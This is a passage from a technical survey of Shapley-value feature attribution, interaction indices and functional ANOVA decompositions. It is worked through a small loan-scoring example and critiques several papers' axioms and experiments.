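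Frye and colleagues also question what it means for a model to ignore a feature. If the other features determine a person's sex, a programmer can replace sex in the model's formula with an expression in those features. The new formula no longer contains sex, so the marginal attribution of sex is zero, but the model makes the same prediction for every real person. In an experiment with census data, they retrained an income model to suppress its dependence on sex. The retrained model's predictions agreed with the original's on 98.5% of the data. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional explanations of the two models remained similar.

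Miroshnikov and colleagues show that this can happen without any attempt to hide something. Let x₁ and x₂ be nearly identical measurements with mean zero, and consider the models

f_α = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃, with α between 0 and 1.

All these models make nearly the same predictions on real data. The marginal attributions of the first two features are (1 + α)x₁ and (1 − α)x₂, so they range from an equal split to all the credit for x₁. The conditional attributions stay close to x₁ and x₂ for every α. A bank that uses marginal attributions could therefore retrain its model and give an applicant quite different reasons for almost the same score.

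But the models do respond differently when x₂ alone changes. Whether the marginal attributions are unstable or accurate depends on whether that response matters to the user. The two sides disagree about fairness for the same reason. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional attributions could make a model look sensitive to a feature that it rightly ignores. Chen and colleagues (2020) consider credit for an excluded feature useful because it can reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute through correlated ones. But the credit alone can't show whether that reliance is unfair.

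Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model on peer-to-peer loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

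The second experiment used data on gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, which are zero for the dropped genes. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours.

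Chen and colleagues are right that the two games suit different purposes. An engineer who wants to know how the program responds to its inputs should use the marginal game, and a biologist looking for informative genes has a reason to prefer the conditional one. An applicant can't learn from either game how her score would change if she found a job, because the job might also help her save.

Realistic replacements do not always help, even when the question is clear. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) examined a language model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Both random and conditional replacements ranked the words misleadingly. One problem is that a plausible substitute can have a strong effect of its own. Changing "plot" to "practice" in "plot is fun but brief" raised the probability of a negative review from 0.03 to 0.51. Lu recommends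 replacements that carry no information about the label.

### Estimating conditional and causal games

The marginal game is easy to estimate by averaging over rows of a data set. The conditional game is harder because, as Chen and colleagues note in their survey, a data set may contain nobody else who is exactly 5.879 feet tall. Frye and colleagues suggest either training a generative model to fill in plausible values for the absent features or training a separate model to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs. The second approach works because the conditional expectation is the prediction that minimizes mean squared error.

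Estimating conditional Shapley values by regression works best with a separate model for each coalition, but training so many models is slow. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this with TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. It takes a new data set as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. In most of their tests on simulated and real data, TabPFN gave the most accurate Shapley values. In the rest, it was only slightly less accurate than the best method and much faster. Methods that assume normally distributed features had an advantage when the simulated features fit that assumption, but were much less accurate when they didn't. Olsen and Christensen evaluated every coalition, which limited them to data sets with few features.

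Users also need to know how uncertain these estimates are. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that the current packages shapr and xplainfi do not provide confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importance. It proposes a method for a global measure, each feature's contribution to the variance of the predictions.

Earlier methods for the causal game required deriving and estimating a separate formula for each coalition. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system, using a graph that the user supplies. They can then simulate any intervention by fixing the features in S and letting the effects spread. They also save time by recognising coalitions that must have equal values. For example, if A affects the outcome only through B, {A,B} has the same value as {B}. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled joining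 orders, explaining one simulated instance took about 21 minutes, versus 26 without any shortcuts.

Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is the weak point, because their estimates are sensitive to mistakes in it. The direction of dependence is clear when one feature is calculated from another. *RelShap* (2026) analyses a linear model in which x₁ determines x₂ but x₂ alone does not determine x₁. Half of the attribution that x₂ receives in the marginal game moves to x₁.

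In other cases the user may not know the direction of causation. *Causal SHAP* (2025) therefore uses an algorithm to infer the graph from the data, but data alone often can't determine which way an arrow points. The figures for the loan population are equally consistent with savings causing employment, perhaps because savings pay for a move to a city with more jobs. Reversing the arrow changes the causal Shapley value of the job from 2.03 to 0.98 and that of savings from 0.63 to 1.68.

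## Measuring interactions between features

Shapley values give only one number per feature, whichever game an analyst chooses, so they cannot show that two features matter mainly in combination. The loan model has the same Shapley values as a linear model without interactions. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives the example of a film review containing the words "it is not a bad movie", which a classifier rates as positive. LIME gives both "not" and "bad" a strong negative influence, yet removing either word would make the classifier rate the review as negative.

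An interaction index assigns numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. Researchers have proposed several such indices, which can give the same pair of features opposite signs. All the indices below are linear, so we can compare them by the numbers each one assigns for a single unanimity game.

### Discrete derivatives

The job adds 2 points to the empty coalition and 6 points once savings are present. The difference of 4 points is the discrete derivative of the pair at the empty coalition. For any features i and j and any coalition T that contains neither, the discrete derivative is

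Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

Swapping i and j doesn't change the derivative, so the job also makes savings worth 4 points more. If the missed payment is already present, the job adds 2 points without savings and 3 points with them, so the derivative is only 1.

For a larger group S, the definition is

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all L ⊆ S.

This equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients a(S ∪ L) over all L ⊆ T. When T is empty, the sum is a(S). For the job and savings with the missed payment present, it is 4 − 3 = 1.

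The derivative of three features is the change in a pair's derivative when the third feature joins, here 1 − 4 = −3, and it is the same whichever feature joins third. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, warn against reading a zero derivative as a lack of interaction, because it means only that the whole group has no simultaneous interaction. If the loan model lost its last term, the derivative of all three features would be zero, but the job and savings would still reinforce each other.

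Negative interaction indices are as ambiguous as negative Möbius coefficients. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that these indices do not show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. For example, the pair's derivative is −1 both in u₁ + u₂ − u₁₂, where either feature is enough, and in u₁ − u₁₂, where feature 2 cancels feature 1.

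### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

A pair of features can have a different derivative at every coalition, so an index has to average these derivatives, as the Shapley value averages marginal contributions. Owen defined one such average for pairs in 1972, and according to Fujimoto and colleagues, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Michel Grabisch extended it to larger groups, and Grabisch and Roubens derived it from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999).

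This Shapley interaction index treats the members of a group S as a single player. That player and the remaining features join in random order, and the index is the expected derivative of S at the coalition of features that join before the merged player. For the job and savings, the only other feature is the missed payment, which joins first half the time, so the index is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

In a unanimity game u_T whose group T contains S, the derivative is 1 if all the other members of T have already joined and 0 otherwise. The fused player and those other members make |T| − |S| + 1 players, and each is equally likely to join last. The index is therefore

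I(S) = Σ a(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all T that contain S.

This again gives 4 − 3/2 = 2.5 for the job and savings, and −3/2 = −1.5 for each of the other two pairs.

Grabisch and Roubens use four axioms. Linearity and symmetry carry over directly from single features to groups. The other two are

- Dummy: if a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, the feature gets that amount and every larger group containing it gets zero. Null features are the case where the amount is zero.

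- Recursion: the index of S equals the index of S without feature j when j is always present, minus the same index when j is always absent.

Grabisch and Roubens prove that linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom make the index a weighted sum of derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the coalitions. Recursion then determines the values for all larger groups from those for single features. For example, the job's Shapley value is 4.5 in the game where savings are always present and 2 in the game where they are always absent, so the pair's value is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. If the values for single features must also add up to v(N), they are the Shapley values, and the Shapley interaction index is the only index that meets all these conditions.

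Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and replace it with one about partnerships. A partnership is a group whose members have no effect until all of them are present. The new axiom requires that the interaction within a partnership equal the value of a single player who takes its place. In the game −3u₁₂₃, the job and savings form a partnership. A player who replaced them would share the −3 equally with the missed payment, so the pair's interaction is −1.5. The partnership axiom is easier to defend than the recursive one, and it explains the denominator in the formula, where S counts as one player.

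The Banzhaf interaction index instead gives every coalition the same weight. Each member of T outside S is present with probability 1/2, so S receives a(T)/2^(|T|−|S|). With three features, the pairs get the same values as before, because each value is an average over only two coalitions. For a group of four, a pair gets a quarter of the coefficient instead of a third.

Patel and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf index for explaining models. One of their axioms requires that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of their separate values. If the bank treats the job and savings as a single feature, its Banzhaf value is 5.5, the sum of 3.25 and 2.25. The Shapley values of the job and savings add up to 5, but the merged feature has a Shapley value of 5.5, and the missed payment's Shapley value drops from −1 to −1.5 although the model has not changed. This is a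 good argument for the Banzhaf index where the division into features is arbitrary, as with image patches.

### Dividing the score among groups

These two indices do not divide up the score. The loan's three Shapley values already account for all 4 points, and the pairs' Shapley interaction indices add another −0.5. To divide up the score, one can choose a maximum group size k, called the order, report only groups of up to k features, and require their numbers to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

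Linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and this version of efficiency no longer determine a unique rule. In the game u₁₂₃ at order 2, symmetry gives every feature the same value p and every pair the same value q. Efficiency then requires only that 3p + 3q = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. At order 1 there are no pairs, so p must be 1/3.

Dhamdhere and colleagues choose p = 0. Their Shapley-Taylor index uses an additional axiom, interaction distribution, which gives a group smaller than k no share of a larger group's coefficient. Each group smaller than k therefore keeps only its own Möbius coefficient, and the coefficient of any group larger than k is divided among its subsets of exactly k features. One can also define the index using the orders in which features join. In each order, the last k members of T to join receive the whole of a(T). All groups of k members are equally likely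 to be last, so each gets, on average, a(T) divided by the number of such groups.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from another property of the Shapley value. Suppose we approximate v(S) by adding up one number for each member of S, and require the approximation to be exact for the empty and full coalitions. The Shapley values then minimize the squared error when each other coalition has the weight

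(n − 1) / [C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

Faith-Shap uses the same weights but also fits a number for every group of up to k features. Tsai and colleagues prove that, of all the indices produced by such a fit with positive weights, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. If every coalition has the same weight and no coalition's value has to be matched exactly, the result is their Faith-Banzhaf index. In the loan example, Faith-Banzhaf is the earlier least-squares fit without the triple term.

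*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) defines n-Shapley values, where n is the order, not the number of features. At order 2, the value of each pair is its Shapley interaction index, and the value of each feature is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the indices of all pairs that contain it. Higher orders repeat this correction with Bernoulli numbers as weights.

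### Five indices on one unanimity game

The table below shows the numbers that the order-2 indices assign in the game u_T, where T is a group of t ≥ 2 features. The columns for t = 3 and t = 4 list the number for each feature, then for each pair.

| Index | Each feature in T | Each pair in T | t = 3 | t = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/3 | 1 + t/2 |
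| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t−1) | 1/2^(t−2) | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/8, 1/4 | t²/2^(t−1) |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2/[t(t − 1)] | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(t − 1) | −1/6, 1/2 | −1/4, 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] | 6/[t(t + 1)] | −1/6, 1/2 | −1/5, 3/10 | 1 |

When t = 2, the last three rows all give 0 to each feature and 1 to the pair. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these three indices give the same values whenever the model has no interactions above the chosen order and the analyst uses a suitable game, such as the marginal one. The indices therefore differ only in where they assign the effects of groups too large to report.

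All three indices also agree with the Shapley value. In each of the last three rows, splitting each pair's number equally between its two members gives every feature a total of 1/t. The indices differ in how much of that total they count as the feature's own effect and how much as interaction.

Applying the table to the loan game, 2u₁ + u₂ + 4u₁₂ − 3u₁₂₃, gives these numbers:

| Index | Job | Savings | Missed payment | Job, savings | Job, missed payment | Savings, missed payment | Total |
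|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3.25 | 2.25 | −0.75 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 4.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Faith-Shap and n-Shapley | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 4 |

The interaction indices for a pair all average the same derivative, but with different weights. If the missed payment is present with probability z, the expected derivative for the job and savings is 4 − 3z. The Shapley index averages this evenly over z from 0 to 1, and the Banzhaf index takes its value at z = 1/2, as on the diagonal of the multilinear extension. Shapley-Taylor uses the density 2(1 − z), which gives more weight to small coalitions, and Faith-Shap uses 6z(1 − z), which gives more weight to medium-sized ones. Because 4 − 3z is linear, every weighting that is symmetric around 1/2 gives 2.5,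 so the Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap indices all equal 2.5, while Shapley-Taylor gives 3.

Faith-Shap gives the missed payment half a point, although a missed payment never raises anyone's score. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives it 0 but fits the game less well overall. The sum of the Shapley-Taylor numbers for all groups inside a coalition is exact for single features and 1 point too low for each pair. The same sum for Faith-Shap is half a point too high for each single feature and half a point too low for each pair. The total squared error is 3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1.5 for Faith-Shap.

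### A majority vote and a cross term

Dhamdhere and colleagues use two small games to argue against the Shapley interaction index. The first has three features and is worth 1 when at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Its Möbius coefficients are 0 for each feature, 1 for each pair and −2 for all three. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is 1 − 2/2 = 0, and that of all three features is −2. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives 0 to each feature and 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 to each pair.

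Dhamdhere and colleagues find the zeros unreasonable, because a majority depends entirely on features acting together. They also report that as voters are added, the sum of the Shapley interaction indices over all groups grows without limit in magnitude and alternates in sign, although the game's value never exceeds 1.

The value for each pair is zero because it averages two opposite effects. Two voters reinforce each other when the third is absent, with a derivative of +1, and duplicate each other when the third is present, with a derivative of −1. Shapley-Taylor's 1/3 doesn't show this reversal either. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives the majority game and the unanimity game u₁₂₃ the same values, 0 for each feature and 1/3 for each pair, so nobody could tell from them whether two votes are enough or all three are necessary. Faith-Shap gives the two games different values, but it gives the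 majority game 1/3 for each feature and 0 for each pair, as if the model averaged the votes. Some confusion of this kind is inevitable, because an order-2 explanation has six numbers and a three-feature game has seven coefficients.

The second game comes from the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the three pairs add up to 1.5c, more than the c contributed by the cross term. Dhamdhere and colleagues then define each feature's main effect as its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair indices, and print the result as 1 − c/3.

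But their definition gives

1 + c/3 − (1/2)(c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

With this correction, the values for the features and pairs add up to 3 + c, as efficiency requires. With the printed value, the total would be c/2 too low. The main effect therefore becomes negative when c exceeds 6, not 3.

The objection still holds after the correction, and it also applies to n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap, which give the same main effects for three features. With c = 12, both give each feature a main effect of −1, although every feature raises the output of every coalition it joins. Someone who read only the main effects would conclude that all three features lower the score.

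### Efficiency, recursion or a good fit

Tsai and colleagues reply that Shapley-Taylor assigns all higher-order effects to groups of size k, the largest it scores, and that the values for smaller groups describe only what happens near the baseline. In their example, eleven people work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing, and a team of m ≥ 2 people achieves m − p·m(m − 1)/2, because each pair has a probability p of not cooperating. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, while Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1.

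The positive sign comes from the empty coalition alone. The derivative of a pair is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 in all larger teams, so it is negative in 511 of the 512 coalitions that the other nine people can form. Shapley-Taylor gives the empty coalition enough weight to more than offset the other 511. When all the players are interchangeable, the order-2 Shapley-Taylor numbers depend only on what one person achieves alone and what the full team achieves. With p = 0.2 both are zero, so every Shapley-Taylor number is zero, although teams of two to ten people all achieve something.

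The example favours Faith-Shap because a formula with one term per person and one per pair describes the game perfectly except when people work alone. Faith-Shap wrongly gives 0.95 for someone working alone, who achieves nothing. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that their top-order numbers mix effects of different sizes, and they suggest raising the order, which makes the explanation longer.

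Efficiency lets the applicant account for all 4 points, but p and q can still take very different values. Of the three extra conditions, recursion gives a pair's number the clearest meaning on its own. The 2.5 for the job and savings is how much the job's Shapley value rises if savings are always present instead of always absent. It stays the same whether or not the analyst reports groups of three, whereas at order 3 Shapley-Taylor's number for the pair rises from 3 to 4 and Faith-Shap's from 2.5 to 4. Tsai and colleagues see this dependence on the order as an advantage, since an explanation limited to small groups has to include the effects of larger groups in the numbers it reports.

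A close fit is most useful for predicting the model's output for other coalitions. For example, adding the missed payment to the job and savings lowers the score by 3 points, where Faith-Shap predicts a drop of 2.5 and Shapley-Taylor a drop of 2. But for an applicant who wants to know what a missed payment does by itself, only Shapley-Taylor gives the correct effect of zero.

These conflicts arise only because the explanation leaves out large groups. When it includes every group, the Möbius coefficients add up to the score, satisfy the recursive axiom and reproduce every v(S) exactly, and all three efficient indices equal them. But explaining 20 features this way takes more than a million numbers, compared with 210 at order 2.

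### Interactions in trained models

The first applications of Shapley-Taylor looked for patterns that people would recognise. Dhamdhere and colleagues examined a hundred film reviews with a neural network that scores sentiment. In a review that promised readers they "won't be disappointed", the interaction due to the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in the score. In a random forest that predicted Boston house prices, most of the influential pairs were substitutes. When the predicted price was below average, for example, the features had negative main effects but positive interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues suspected that correlations between the features caused this. These findings are plausible, but there were no known correct interactions to compare them with.

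Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measure how one feature changes another feature's attribution by treating that attribution as the payoff of a new game. In the loan example, the job's Shapley value is 2 when savings and the missed payment are both masked, 4 when only the missed payment is masked, 2 when only savings are masked, and 3 when neither is. The effect of savings on the job's attribution is the Shapley value of savings in the new game, which is the average of 4 − 2 and 3 − 2, or 1.5. The job has the same effect on the attribution of savings, and the two effects add up to 3, the Shapley-Taylor number for the pair. Baniecki and colleagues prove that this always holds. Their method also works with attributions other than Shapley values, for which the two effects can differ.

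They tested it on models that score how well a text matches an image. Each test image was a grid of four labelled pictures, and the text named one to four of the objects. An explanation scored well if it linked each word to the picture of the object it named. Random guessing would score 0.25.

On CLIP with four objects, an existing method based on the model's attention scored 0.25, and the version that measured the effect of each word scored 0.90. A method based on weighted Banzhaf interactions scored 0.79, and one based on gradients scored 0.86. With one object, the new version raised the attention method's score only from 0.77 to 0.84. On the larger model MetaCLIP-2 with four objects, the new version and the gradient method both scored 0.86, and the Banzhaf method scored 0.75.

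The jump from 0.25 to 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because the original attention method can hardly do better than chance with four objects. It produces one map for the whole text, so it cannot link different words to different pictures. The comparison with the Banzhaf and gradient methods is fairer and shows a smaller advantage. The test also assumes that the model itself matches each word to the right picture. If it does not, an accurate explanation would get a low score.

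## Decomposing models with continuous inputs

The loan coefficients 2, 1, 4 and −3 describe a single applicant, at (1,1,1). For an applicant at (x₁,x₂,x₃), the same calculation against the baseline (0,0,0) gives 2x₁, x₂, 4x₁x₂ and −3x₁x₂x₃. Each coefficient is therefore a function of the applicant's values, and these functions add up to the model.

These functions can differ between models that have the same game at a particular input. Adding the term 100x₂(1 − x₂) to the loan model did not change the game at (1,1,1), but it changes the function for savings from x₂ to x₂ + 100x₂(1 − x₂). At x₂ = 1/2, this raises the function's value from 0.5 to 25.5.

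### From games to functions

Let v_x be the game for input x, and let f_S(x) be the Möbius coefficient of S in that game, which is the alternating sum of the values v_x(T) over all T ⊆ S. For the empty group this is v_x(∅), which we now keep as a constant instead of subtracting it. The coefficients of all groups add up to v_x(N), which is f(x), so

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f_N(x).

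A functional decomposition writes a model as the sum of a constant, functions of one feature, functions of two features, and so on. *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) gives general formulas for splitting a function of d variables into 2ᵈ such terms.

Bordt and von Luxburg show that a value function yields a functional decomposition of f if v_x(T) depends only on the values of the features in T and v_x(N) equals f(x). The baseline, marginal, conditional and causal games all meet these conditions. Conversely, every functional decomposition comes from such a game, in which v_x(S) is the sum of the functions for all subsets of S, so choosing a decomposition is the same as choosing a value function.

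Gevaert and Saeys extend this link beyond Shapley values. They show that any attribution method that works by removing features amounts to a functional decomposition plus a set of weights, even if its designers were not thinking of game theory.

### The functional ANOVA

If the features are independent and we average over the absent ones, the constant is the mean of f, and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the average output for people with the value xᵢ, minus that mean. Statisticians call this decomposition the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) credits it to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 and Ilya Sobol' in 1969.

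In this decomposition, each function f_S averages to zero over any feature j in S. For each group T ⊆ S that lacks j, the terms v_x(T) and v_x(T ∪ {j}) have opposite signs in the alternating sum for f_S. Averaging over j turns the second term into the first, so they cancel. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) notes that no other decomposition has this property for features uniform on [0,1].

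The functions for two different groups are therefore uncorrelated. At least one feature belongs to only one of the groups, and averaging the product of the two functions over that feature gives zero. So the variance of f is the sum of the variances of the f_S.

### Is x₁x₂ a pure interaction?

The model f = x₁x₂ outputs 1 at the instance (1,1). Against the baseline (0,0), the output is zero unless both features are present, so the whole prediction is an interaction. If absent features are instead averaged out, with both features independent and uniform on [0,1], the mean output is 1/4 and the average output given x₁ alone is x₁/2.

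| Group | Baseline (0,0) | At (1,1) | Uniform average | At (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | x₁/2 − 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | x₂/2 − 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁x₂ | 1 | (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) | 1/4 |

One decomposition attributes the whole prediction to interaction, while the other attributes only a quarter of it. Over the whole population, the functional ANOVA assigns even less to the interaction. The variance of x₁x₂ is 7/144, of which each feature alone accounts for 3/144 and the pair for 1/144, so six sevenths of the variance comes from main effects. This is reasonable because x₂ is 1/2 on average, so raising x₁ usually raises the output.

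Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the baseline. For the function x₁x₂ and a baseline (b₁, b₂), the interaction is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). At (1,1), this equals 1 for the baseline (0,0) but −1 for the baseline (2,0). Calling x₁x₂ a "pure interaction" is therefore meaningful only if the baseline is specified.

Whether an interaction exists is less arbitrary. For every baseline, and for marginal averages, the interaction function is zero everywhere exactly when the model is a sum g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). If the interaction function is zero everywhere, the model equals the sum of its remaining terms, which has this form.

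### What joins the ANOVA to the Möbius transform

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) use "functional ANOVA" to refer to the baseline, marginal and conditional decompositions. They prove that the Möbius coefficient of S in the game for an instance equals the ANOVA function f_S evaluated at that instance. The result requires no assumptions about the model or the data. They acknowledge that it follows directly from the definitions, since both sides are the same alternating sum.

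If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional decompositions coincide. If f is also linear in each feature when the others are fixed, both equal the baseline decomposition whose baseline is the feature means. For independent features uniform on [0,1], the model x₁x₂ meets both conditions, so the baseline (1/2, 1/2) gives the same functions as the uniform average. The model x² is not linear in x, and its average of 1/3 differs from its value at the mean, which is 1/4.

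Fumagalli and colleagues also consider a game for the model as a whole, in which v(S) is the variance of the averaged prediction when the features in S are present. With independent features, the Möbius coefficient of S is the variance of f_S, so it can't be negative. With dependent features, the coefficient also includes covariances between the functions. In a model of California house prices, the pair of latitude and longitude had a negative coefficient, which the researchers interpreted as redundancy. By their theorem, the negative value must come from dependence between features, unless it is an estimation error.

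The framework then classifies explanations by how much of the larger groups' coefficients they include. A feature's pure effect includes none, its partial effect is the Shapley value, and its full effect includes all of them. For the missed payment in the loan example, these effects are 0, −1 and −3. The effects also differed for the word "but" when a sentiment model scored the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Its pure effect was negative, while its Shapley value was positive because it interacted positively with "bad" and "enjoyable".

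### Dependent features

When features are correlated, conditional averages can produce interactions that the model does not have. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing x₁ changes the expected value of x₂ to ρx₁, so the main effects are (1 + ρ)x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂. Their sum differs from f by ρ(x₁ + x₂), so the interaction is −ρ(x₁ + x₂). At (1,1) with ρ = 0.8, the output of 2 splits into main effects of 1.8 each and an interaction of −1.6.

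The generalized functional ANOVA, which Giles Hooker formulated in 2007 building on earlier work by Charles Stone, avoids this. It requires each f_S to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller group of features in S, meaning their product averages to zero. An interaction function therefore contains nothing that its features could predict separately. For x₁ + x₂, the main effects are x₁ and x₂, and the interaction is zero.

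The functions in the Hoeffding decomposition are hard to compute. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) notes that Möbius inversion of the conditional averages gives them only when features are independent. When features are dependent, the functions are still the Möbius coefficients of a game, but we would already need to know them to write down that game.

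Two recent papers give explicit constructions. In one, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) build each f_S from simple functions divided by the probability of the values in S, and find the coefficients by solving a linear system. The solution is unique if every combination of categories has positive probability. An ordinary computer can solve the full system for up to about 10,000 combinations.

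*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) does the same for continuous features, using polynomials divided by the joint density of the features in S. It assumes that each feature has a bounded range and that the joint density of all the features lies between two positive numbers. Many data sets violate the second condition. For example, if the features include age and years worked, the density is zero at age 25 with 30 years worked. In both papers, splitting each f_S equally among its features gives attributions that match the usual Shapley values when features are independent.

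### Synergy functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, study the baseline decomposition and call its terms synergy functions. The loan model's synergy functions are its four terms. Each is zero whenever any of its features is at the baseline, which is how Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a pure interaction.

They prove that synergy functions are the only way to assign an interaction to every group of features that satisfies four axioms:

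- The interactions of all non-empty groups add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- A group gets zero if it contains a feature that the model ignores.
- If a group gets zero for one model, adding that model to another does not change the group's interaction in the other.
- A group gets zero if its features have no effect while all other features are at the baseline.

The last axiom excludes the functional ANOVA. When x₂ is zero, changing x₁ has no effect on x₁x₂, yet the functional ANOVA gives x₁ the main effect x₁/2 − 1/4. The theorem therefore can't settle whether x₁x₂ is a pure interaction, because it assumes that a feature at its baseline value is absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state this assumption and warn that their tools may be unsuitable for a model with no such baseline.

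### Integrated gradients and monomials

The Shapley value splits each synergy function equally among its features, whatever the function's form. For f = x₁²x₂ at (1,1), with a baseline of zero, the only synergy function is f itself, so each feature gets 1/2.

Integrated gradients takes the form into account. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t from 0 to 1.

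In the example, the path from the baseline to the instance consists of the points (t,t). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, which is 2t² on the path and integrates to 2/3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁², which is t² on the path and integrates to 1/3. In general, when the model is a monomial (a product of powers of the features) and the baseline is zero, each feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents.

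Sundararajan and Najmi relate integrated gradients to the Shapley value. They divide each feature's change from baseline to instance into many small equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, the total Shapley value of a feature's steps approaches that feature's integrated gradient, provided f is smooth.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that monomials determine the entire method. Their argument has three steps:

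1. A Taylor polynomial of f around the baseline is a weighted sum of monomials.
2. If the method is linear, its results for monomials determine its results for every Taylor polynomial.
3. If the results for the Taylor polynomials converge to the result for f, they determine that too.

Integrated gradients is therefore the only attribution method that meets these conditions and divides monomials in proportion to their exponents. The theorem covers only analytic functions, so it excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, although smooth functions can approximate such networks as closely as desired.

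The third step also needs a Taylor series that converges all the way from the baseline to the instance. Not every analytic function has one, contrary to what Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write. For example, the series for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) around s = 0 converges only for s between −π and π, so it diverges at the loan applicant's log-odds of 4. One could repair the argument by using other polynomials that approximate both the function and its derivatives.

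Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think x₁ should get more credit than x₂ in the model x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, and they call the equal split "unsophisticated". Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the total. But the exponent depends on how someone chose to record the feature. Suppose x₁ is the side of a square plot of land and x₂ is the price per unit of area, so the plot's price is x₁²x₂. If the land registry records the area instead of the side, the model becomes simply the product of the two features. The share that integrated gradients gives to the plot's size then falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the plot and its price are the same. Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 in both cases.

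Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values also differ for min(x₁, x₂) at (5,1) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₂, which is the smaller number all along the path. The baseline Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output is zero unless both features are present. Sundararajan and Najmi incorrectly print them as 2.5 and −1.5. Giving all the credit to x₂ is more useful to someone who wants to raise the output slightly, since only a change in x₂ would do so.

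Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best method exists, and recommend choosing one to suit the application.

### Generalized additive models

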